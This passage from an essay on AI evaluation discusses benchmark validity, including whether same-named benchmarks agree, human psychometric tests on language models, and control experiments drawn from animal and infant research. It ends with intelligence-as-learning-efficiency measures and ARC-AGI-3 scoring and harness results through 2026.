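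Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the whole approach as too concerned with correlation. On their account, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and heating the mercury makes it expand. An olympiad test would be valid only if models have a real property that deserves the name "reasoning ability" and this property produces the scores. If one model beat another because its developers had trained it on more old olympiad problems, the test would not be a valid measure of reasoning, however well its scores matched those from other tests.

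Meeting this standard takes experiments. Sühr and colleagues note that psychologists proposed working memory in 1974 and needed decades to separate it from short-term memory. AI researchers have an advantage, because they can change a model's training data, parameters or instructions, run the same test again and see whether the score changes as their theory predicts. Freiesleben doubts that researchers can meet the first condition, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and mechanistic interpretability has so far mostly identified the mechanisms behind narrow behaviours such as addition.

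The two accounts differ less in practice than in theory. If one ability caused the scores on several reasoning tests, the scores should normally correlate, so on either account a lack of correlation counts against the claim that the tests measure one ability. Finding a correlation would satisfy Cronbach and Meehl but not Borsboom and colleagues. Regnault's comparisons of thermometers had the same limitation, since agreement among thermometers did not by itself show that they measured temperature.

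### Do tests with the same name agree?

In September 2026 a team from several universities and Microsoft published a large check of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted 17 of the benchmarks under four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 under seven safety concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. The labels followed the benchmark makers' descriptions or the categories in HELM. They then ranked the models on every benchmark and calculated Spearman's correlation, a measure of agreement much like Kendall's τ, for each pair of rankings. If the labels are accurate, benchmarks that share a label should correlate strongly with each other and less strongly with the rest.

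They first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four were saturated, and on the other four the scores depended on the format of the answers. The instructions for bAbI, one of the latter four, call for a single-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 questions need a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that follows the instructions gets these questions wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

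Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same name agreed consistently, but many safety benchmarks did not. Correlations between benchmarks with the same name were frequently near zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. A buyer who wants the least biased model could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which test of "bias" they used. These tests could all be sound if they measure different kinds of bias, but then giving them the same name is misleading.

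The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other, and only summarisation stood apart. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with the individual answers. They used a standard statistical model in which each AI system has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

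For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this model once with a single θ for both and once with a separate θ for each, and then predicted answers they had held back. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.011 when one test was of reasoning and the other of knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were of reasoning. The distinction between reasoning and knowledge therefore didn't help to predict which AI systems would answer which questions correctly. The method can detect a real difference, since the gain was 0.062 between tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

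Agreement between benchmarks often depended more on how testers marked the answers than on the subject. Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks into multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by a model judge. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a named subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with other tests of refusal.

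Some individual benchmarks seem to have the wrong name. BBQ is a test of social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct reply is that the passage doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just be a poor reader. Desai and colleagues tested this with a simple difference:

average correlation with reasoning tests − average correlation with other bias tests

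They counted only the strength of the correlations and ignored their signs. BBQ's accuracy score came out at 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), which means that it behaves more like a measure of reasoning than of bias. It is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model, so a company could announce progress on bias when its model had only become better at reading carefully. By contrast, OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fitted its own label far better than any capability label.

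The finding about reasoning and knowledge is less secure than the one about BBQ, because the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and large models beat small ones at nearly everything. This could make reasoning and knowledge scores rise together, just as shoe size and reading ability do among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of overall ability, which researchers can estimate with latent-variable models fitted across many benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge might be distinguishable among models of similar overall ability. The models' age doesn't explain the pattern, which held for those released before October 2024 and for those released after.

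Zhang and colleagues in Hardt's group found that benchmarks on different subjects ranked models more similarly once every model had the same preparation. This helps someone who wants a dependable ranking, but the more similar the rankings are, the less reason there is to believe that each benchmark measures the separate ability named in its title.

### Human tests on machines

Sühr and colleagues think it is a mistake to make up for poorly validated AI benchmarks by borrowing tests that psychologists have validated on people. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the device may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

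Sühr and colleagues argue that a language model's score on a human personality test does not measure the human trait unless someone validates the test again on models. They give two main reasons. The first is that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, which doesn't include language models, so the link between answers and trait may not hold for them. The second is that the trait itself may not apply to models, because psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and it isn't clear that a model has feelings.

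Part of this can be checked. In a simple measurement model, the answer X to a question depends on the trait ξ:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is a constant, ε is noise, and λ, the "loading", is how strongly the trait affects the answer. A test has measurement invariance if people and models with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers, which requires the same λ in both groups. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times and looked at an item about being inventive, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4. With standardised scores, the squared loading is the share of the variation that the trait explains:

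0.60² = 36% for people, and 0.25² ≈ 6% for GPT-4

The results from Sühr and colleagues are decent evidence against personality tests for language models, but weaker evidence against ability tests. The researchers treated 100 runs of one model as 100 people, which they admit is disputable, and had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. Ability tests also have right answers, unlike personality questionnaires, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it.

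Intelligence tests have a different weakness, described in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can study the tasks in a human test, work out a general solution themselves and write it into a program, as happened with ANALOGY in the 1960s. The score then mostly reflects the programmer's intelligence. The paper recommends using psychologists' methods of test design instead of their tests, which is close to what Sühr and colleagues want.

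Freiesleben has the best reply. People who hear that a model can "reason" will take the word to mean what it means for a person, and will expect the abilities that usually come with it. If researchers invent new constructs for machines but keep the old words, they will mislead people. It is better to start with the human theory, test whether the relations it describes hold for models, and revise it where they don't. Freiesleben accepts that validity doesn't transfer automatically, but denies that researchers should therefore stop using human tests.

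Tests for humans don't always meet this standard either. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack reports that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. It is unfair to treat poor validation as a problem only for AI benchmarks, though it is still a fault in them.

Sühr and colleagues are right about who has to supply the evidence, but wrong to tell researchers to stop giving human tests to models. The only way to find out whether a human test works on models is to give it to some, as Sühr and colleagues did with GPT-4. The study must be one whose results could contradict the claim. Many studies of AI "personality" fail this requirement, since they only compare a model's average scores with human averages. Human averages lie near the middle of the scale, and the questionnaires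 score some items in reverse, so a program that ticks "agree strongly" every time can score as having an ordinary personality.

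## The view that AI should be tested with controlled experiments, as infants and animals are

Psychologists who study infants and animals are used to subjects that can't explain their answers and may not think as human adults do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wants AI researchers to adopt their methods. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of Mitchell's keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, argues that the field needs more rigorous methods rather than harder benchmarks. Mitchell still thought so in August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). The keynote set out six principles:

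1. Beware of seeing human traits in anything that looks or sounds human. An expression that means happiness in a baby means terror in a monkey.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to test rival explanations.
3. Vary the questions, to find out whether success depends on their exact form.
4. Ask how the system got its answer, for instance by having it state the rule it used.
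5. Separate competence from performance.
6. Study the mistakes, and publish negative results.

The main arguments for this view are that control experiments keep researchers from overestimating a system's abilities, and that distinguishing competence from performance often keeps researchers from underestimating them.

### The horse that could do arithmetic

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans became famous as "the first thinking animal". Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to do sums, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music.

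People suspected that Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was signalling the answers, but Hans could perform when von Osten was absent. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* recounts that the psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled 13 experts to investigate, and they found no trickery. Many scientists were convinced that the horse could think, although there were other possible explanations besides deliberate fraud.

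The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested one explanation for Hans's correct answers, that the horse was reading signals the questioners didn't know they were giving. If Hans could add, he wouldn't need a questioner who knew the answer, or one he could see, so Pfungst varied both. Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and was in view, but only 6% when von Osten didn't know it. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

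Pfungst then found the signal (Center for Inquiry, 2013). After asking a question, people stooped very slightly, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the right number, they straightened up, and Hans stopped. Pfungst couldn't suppress these movements even when he tried. A second report, in December 1904, concluded that Hans could not reason and that von Osten had trained the horse without meaning to.

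Harder sums would not have revealed any of this, because Hans could "solve" an equation as easily as 2 + 3 as long as the questioner knew the answer. This is the best argument for Mitchell's preference for better methods over harder tests.

Psychologists don't always follow their own advice, though. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complained that too many animal studies still got through peer review without proper controls for accidental cues.

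### Do babies prefer a helper?

Mitchell's other example from psychology is a dispute that has lasted almost twenty years. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and two colleagues showed a puppet show to infants aged 6 and 10 months. A wooden shape with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and slid back down. In one scene a helper puppet pushed the climber to the top, and in another a hinderer puppet pushed it to the bottom. When the infants could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, most chose the helper. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that infants judge individuals by how they treat others. They had run controls for simpler preferences, such as a liking for upward movement.

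The experimenters had missed another possible explanation. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and babies might just like bouncing. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, varied where the climber bounced and showed each version to 16 ten-month-olds.

| Where the climber bounced | Chose the helper | Chose the hinderer |
|---|---|---|
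| At the top, after help | 12 | 4 |
| At the bottom, after hindrance | 4 | 12 |
| In both places | 8 | 8 |

The infants' choices followed the bounce. If infants chose at random, the probability that at least 12 of 16 would pick a particular puppet is

(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.038

where the numbers in brackets count the ways in which 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 infants could make that choice. That is fairly good evidence from a small experiment. Scarf and colleagues also guarded against the Clever Hans problem: parents closed their eyes, and the experimenter who offered the puppets didn't know which was which.

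Hamlin replied in 2015 with *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, which found that infants preferred the helper only when the climber gazed towards its goal. Differences in Scarf's puppet show might have stopped infants from seeing that the climber wanted to get up the hill. But when Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin, in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), including Hamlin, ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories and found no significant preference. They concluded that the effect is weaker than previously estimated, doesn't exist, or develops later.

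McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that the null result could reflect the infants, the method or even the COVID-19 pandemic. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a different story, in which one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away. Infants looked more at the helper. The 37-laboratory study is strong evidence against the hill experiment's finding, but much weaker evidence against the idea that infants prefer helpers.

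Mitchell admires how each group in this dispute proposed a specific rival explanation and tested it, which AI researchers rarely do with each other's results.

### An alphabet in the wrong order

One AI result was tested this way. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 analogy problems. In one kind, the letters *a b c d* change to *a b c e*, and the solver must change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter problem, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy about new problems.

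The rival explanation was that the problems weren't new to GPT-3. Several websites discuss similar letter puzzles, and the alphabet is common in training data. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) therefore used a made-up alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r q a*. If *x y l k* changes to *x y l b*, the last letter has moved two places along this alphabet, so *t n j r* should become *t n j a*. Undergraduates did well. GPT-3 scored below 10% on all four types of problem that require a new letter. It did much better when it only had to sort the letters or remove a repeated one.

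Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger study with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They rearranged between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, but the changes lowered the models' scores a lot. On the most complex problems, both people and models did badly (26% for people, 20% for GPT-4), so the added difficulty mostly hid the difference between them.

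Lewis and Mitchell also altered some number puzzles from the original study. Each original puzzle was a three-by-three grid with a pattern and a blank to fill in at the bottom right. They moved the blank in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| | Original puzzles | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

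GPT-4 outscored people on the original puzzles but scored far below them when the blank was in a different position. Control experiments can also count in a model's favour. Replacing the digits hardly affected GPT-4's score, so its success did not depend on familiar numbers.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that GPT-4 might have understood the analogy but miscounted. Using a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions in a list, and language models were known to count badly. Webb and colleagues gave Hodel and West's problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code only to find the positions of letters, and it did about as well as people.

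This reply is good, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the code, the reasoning or both. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer but let the version with code reason at length first, and they didn't test reasoning without code. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a strange alphabet, which doesn't fit well with a simple inability to count. Still, GPT-4 can hardly have memorised answers in a newly shuffled alphabet, so its success counts against the idea that it could only repeat familiar patterns.

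These results all describe older models, and Lewis and Mitchell left out models trained to reason step by step. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3 had already matched people on a related task that combines word meanings with strings of characters. By September 2026, even small open models could largely solve the "next letter" problems in the normal alphabet after seeing two examples, according to *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), though they were worse at going backwards. Nobody seems to have published results with altered alphabets for the leading models of 2026. They would probably do well, since they can reason at length and run code, and those abilities were enough for GPT-4 to match people in 2024.

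### When a test hides an ability

Webb and colleagues relied on the distinction between competence and performance, which developmental psychologists have argued about for decades. Jean Piaget noticed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later psychologists think the infants do know, but forget to look or can't yet coordinate the movements.

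Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same problem in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested each ability in two ways, one of which made extra demands on the model. For grammar, the demanding version asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the simpler version, they checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability, so it had no question to interpret. For the number puzzles, the demanding version required the model to write the missing digits, while the simpler one only required it to give the right answer a higher probability than the other options.

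In most of the tasks they measured the "demand gap" between the two versions in log odds, where *p* is the share of correct answers:

log odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

demand gap = log odds on the simpler version − log odds on the demanding version

A model that scored 80% on the simpler version and 50% on the demanding one would have a gap of ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39. Larger models had smaller gaps on number puzzles, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage. The trend was not statistically significant for trick questions that invite a wrong intuitive answer. Hu and Frank also followed one model through training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the simpler versions. A failure is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability in a small model than in a large one.

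Part of the gap on the number puzzles may be lucky guessing, because a model that guesses will sometimes favour the right option but almost never write the right digits. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% either way, but its result was only just significant (p = 0.046). The evidence from word prediction was stronger.

Deciding which demands are "extra" is also hard. In Hu and Frank's example, turning sums into word problems adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. They admit that their definition is informal, and many cases are less clear. The special harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 may have removed an unfair obstacle, or it may have done part of the task for the model. The same question applies to Webb and colleagues' use of code, and the answer depends on whether keeping track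 of positions is part of reasoning by analogy.

### Slow experiments and endless doubts

An obvious objection to Mitchell's approach is that the experiments take too long. Psychologists have argued about helpers and hinderers since 2007, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell had finished, so they could test it on letters but not on number grids. Researchers also keep using old results after the models tested have been replaced. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on the letter experiments as evidence that "language models" do badly with altered alphabets.

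But a good control doesn't have to take years. Mitchell is wrong that Pfungst needed four years to explain Clever Hans, since the contents list of Pfungst's *Clever Hans* dates the two reports to 12 September and 9 December 1904, 88 days apart. Models are also far easier to test than babies, who get distracted and can't follow instructions. Thinking of the right control is the slow part, but anyone can then rerun it on a new model, as Webb and colleagues did with problems they downloaded from their critics. Testers needn't reuse the same questions, since 26 letters can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ orders. Developers could still train a model on shuffled alphabets in general, and testers would then need a new kind of variation. But researchers could avoid much of the delay by publishing code that generates fresh problems and running it on each major model when it comes out.

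The other objection is that a sceptic can always ask for one more control. Hodel and West came close to doing this. They considered the claim that GPT-3 could reason about new problems extraordinary, so they wanted extraordinary evidence for it, including proof that neither the problems nor variations of them were in its training data. They conceded that such proof is nearly impossible to get. If so, no test score could have satisfied them on this point.

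The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke answered a similar scepticism about infants in 1998, with guidelines that Scarf and colleagues later followed. Under these guidelines, a hypothesis should not be presumed false until proven true, and anyone who prefers a simpler explanation has to provide evidence for it. The objection that a model might have memorised the answers is therefore only a suggestion until somebody finds a test on which memory and reasoning would give different results. Hodel and West found such a test, using a shuffled alphabet, and its results are much better evidence than their demand for proof about the training data. The same rule applies to a model's defenders, who can't excuse every failure as a problem with the test unless they show, as Webb and colleagues tried to, that the model succeeds when the problem is removed.

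## The view that intelligence is the ability to learn new things efficiently

The shuffled alphabets tested whether a model could cope with something unfamiliar, and some researchers think intelligence consists of this ability. They would score a system on how well it learns and give it as little credit as possible for what it already knows.

### A formula nobody can compute

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a mathematical definition along these lines in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent that enters an environment without knowing its rules. The agent acts, and the environment returns observations and rewards. An agent that works out the rules quickly collects more reward. Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

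Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

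Suppose there were only two environments, a repeating pattern to predict (5 bits) and a maze (15 bits). Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 for the pattern and 0.1 in the maze, and agent B's is the reverse.

Υ(A) = 0.9 ÷ 2⁵ + 0.1 ÷ 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.0281

Υ(B) = 0.1 ÷ 2⁵ + 0.9 ÷ 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.0032

Nobody can calculate the real score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can find K(μ). Proving that a 15-bit program is the shortest one requires finding out what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can identify them in every case.

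The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure the lengths. In a language with a built-in command for mazes, the maze might take 5 bits and the pattern 15, and B would beat A. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition of universal intelligence is not straightforward. They used a random sample of short programs as environments, so their results still depended on the programming language they chose. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as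 a reason to give simpler environments more weight. This weighting matters because an agent could fail at everything complicated and still score well.

### Ten examples or a million

Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent the same credit whether it learned to collect rewards or its designers built the knowledge in. François Chollet, who was then an AI researcher at Google, wanted a measure that could tell the difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that designers can produce high skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, and that the resulting system may be unable to do anything else. The paper therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. For a fixed level of skill, the formula simplifies to

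intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a solution has to go beyond the training examples.

Two systems could both learn to read handwritten letters in an unfamiliar script with 95% accuracy, one after ten examples and the other after a million. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. On Chollet's definition, the ten-example system is much more intelligent, provided that both started with the same knowledge. The difference is less than 100,000-fold because Chollet counts useful information rather than examples, and most of the million letters repeat what earlier ones had shown. If the ten-example system had started with a built-in description of nearly every letter, the million-example system might be the more intelligent one.

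The definition is hard to apply to language models because their training data is mostly secret. Chollet's exact quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute. The practical solution was to design puzzles for which prior knowledge should hardly help.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Most people would call a doctor intelligent for making difficult diagnoses, even if the doctor had learned slowly. Chollet would call the doctor's ability a skill, which he considers the product of intelligence.

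### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet published the first puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), alongside the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the fact that objects persist. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

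*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, describes how well AI systems have done on these puzzles. In 2020 the winner of a public contest solved about 20% of them with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written steps. By 2024 the best score was 53.5%, thanks to models that trained further during the test. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People spend about 300 seconds on each of these, compared with 30 seconds on an original puzzle.

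*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team in the 2025 contest scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 and relied heavily on computer-generated practice puzzles. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize with 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

Practice puzzles are a problem for Chollet's approach because they raise skill by adding experience. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the leading models, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the ARC colour code, describing 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model's training had clearly included ARC data, but this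 doesn't show that it had included millions of similar puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, so they have to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then get through a series of increasingly difficult levels.

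The designers left letters, numbers and recognisable pictures out of the games. They also used program length, much as Legg and Hutter did, to check that the games were different. Two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should be of limited use. ARC Prize tests leading models on 55 of the hidden games.

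### Counting moves

The score for ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number a person takes on a first attempt. At launch the rule for each completed level was

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human actions to AI actions penalises systems that find a solution by trying everything. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

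ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the cap rose to 1.15 in April. According to *VISTA* (2026), the official scoring program now uses

level score = min(1.15, (human actions ÷ AI actions)²)

An AI that needed only 8 actions would score 1.56 without the cap, but the cap limits this to 1.15. The extra credit can make up for inefficient play on another level, but no game can score above 100%.

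Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an AI matches the human number on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on level 4 and never finishes level 5:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 47%

The overall score is the average over all the games.

The "human" in this formula is someone who completed the level, not an average person. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. It first used the second-best result on each level as the human baseline, then in April switched to the median among people who completed the level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, under the old rule, one lucky run could set the standard. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that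 at least two testers finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The forum user momom2 complains in *momom2's Shortform* that the metric guarantees high human scores. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out a related problem with ARC-AGI-2, which arises because designers who try out many puzzles will find a few that two people solve by chance, even though they are too hard for most people. The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3, for which ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games. These criticisms don't affect comparisons between models, since all models face the same standard. But they mean that "100% for humans, below 1% for AI" exaggerated the gap at launch, although the gap between 48% and 1% is still very large.

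### From below 1% to 100%

The highest score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. To see what was going wrong, ARC Prize wrote a strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare it with the recorded reasoning of two later models, as described in its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

The models often identified what an action did without working out its purpose. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which the player has to line up a bucket and dip it to copy a picture. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 discovered that one action turned the bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to combine them to copy the picture. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game like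 Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and bricks, and wasted moves as a result.

Scores rose quickly after that. The table gives results on the hidden games. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), those for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A provider adapter is a harness that uses the model developer's own system for managing memory.

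| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

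The squared scoring rule makes the rise in scores look steeper than the improvement in play, because a model that halves its number of actions on a level quadruples its score. But the rule can't account for most of the change, because efficiency only matters on levels a model finishes, and the early models finished very few.

The newer models also played differently. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and used those rules to plan. The May models had lacked this kind of general picture of a game.

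### Testing a model or its memory

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that the standard harness hid its models' abilities because it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

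OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

The fair comparison is between 13.3% and 38.3%, nearly a threefold difference for the same model on the same games. Many people instead compared the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which overstates the effect because the official score is for the harder, hidden games. For the same reason, OpenAI's result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the hidden games.

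ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers at Duke University developed using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. A harness like this may contain its designers' ideas about how to play, much as the ANALOGY program contained its programmer's solution to an intelligence test.

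OpenAI's settings contain no such ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted the difference, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for both kinds of harness.

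There is a strong case for allowing memory. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly at these games, and their score would not be a good measure of how well they learn. The standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing, is useful for testing how well different models manage with notes alone under the same conditions.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws a stronger conclusion from the September results. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, so the adapter clearly helped more than extra reasoning did. But the title's claim that the score didn't come from the model goes too far. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same kind of memory in OpenAI's July test but scored only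 38.3%, on easier games than those on which Astra scored 99.9%. Although the harness accounts for the difference between Astra's 62.7% and 96.7%, the model accounts for most of its improvement over Sol.

The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. In December, Gemini 4 Argon trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by about 20 points with the standard harness but by 2.5 points with adapters. The gap is smaller with adapters partly because models that use them have nearly saturated the benchmark.

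### Puzzles that nobody could practise for

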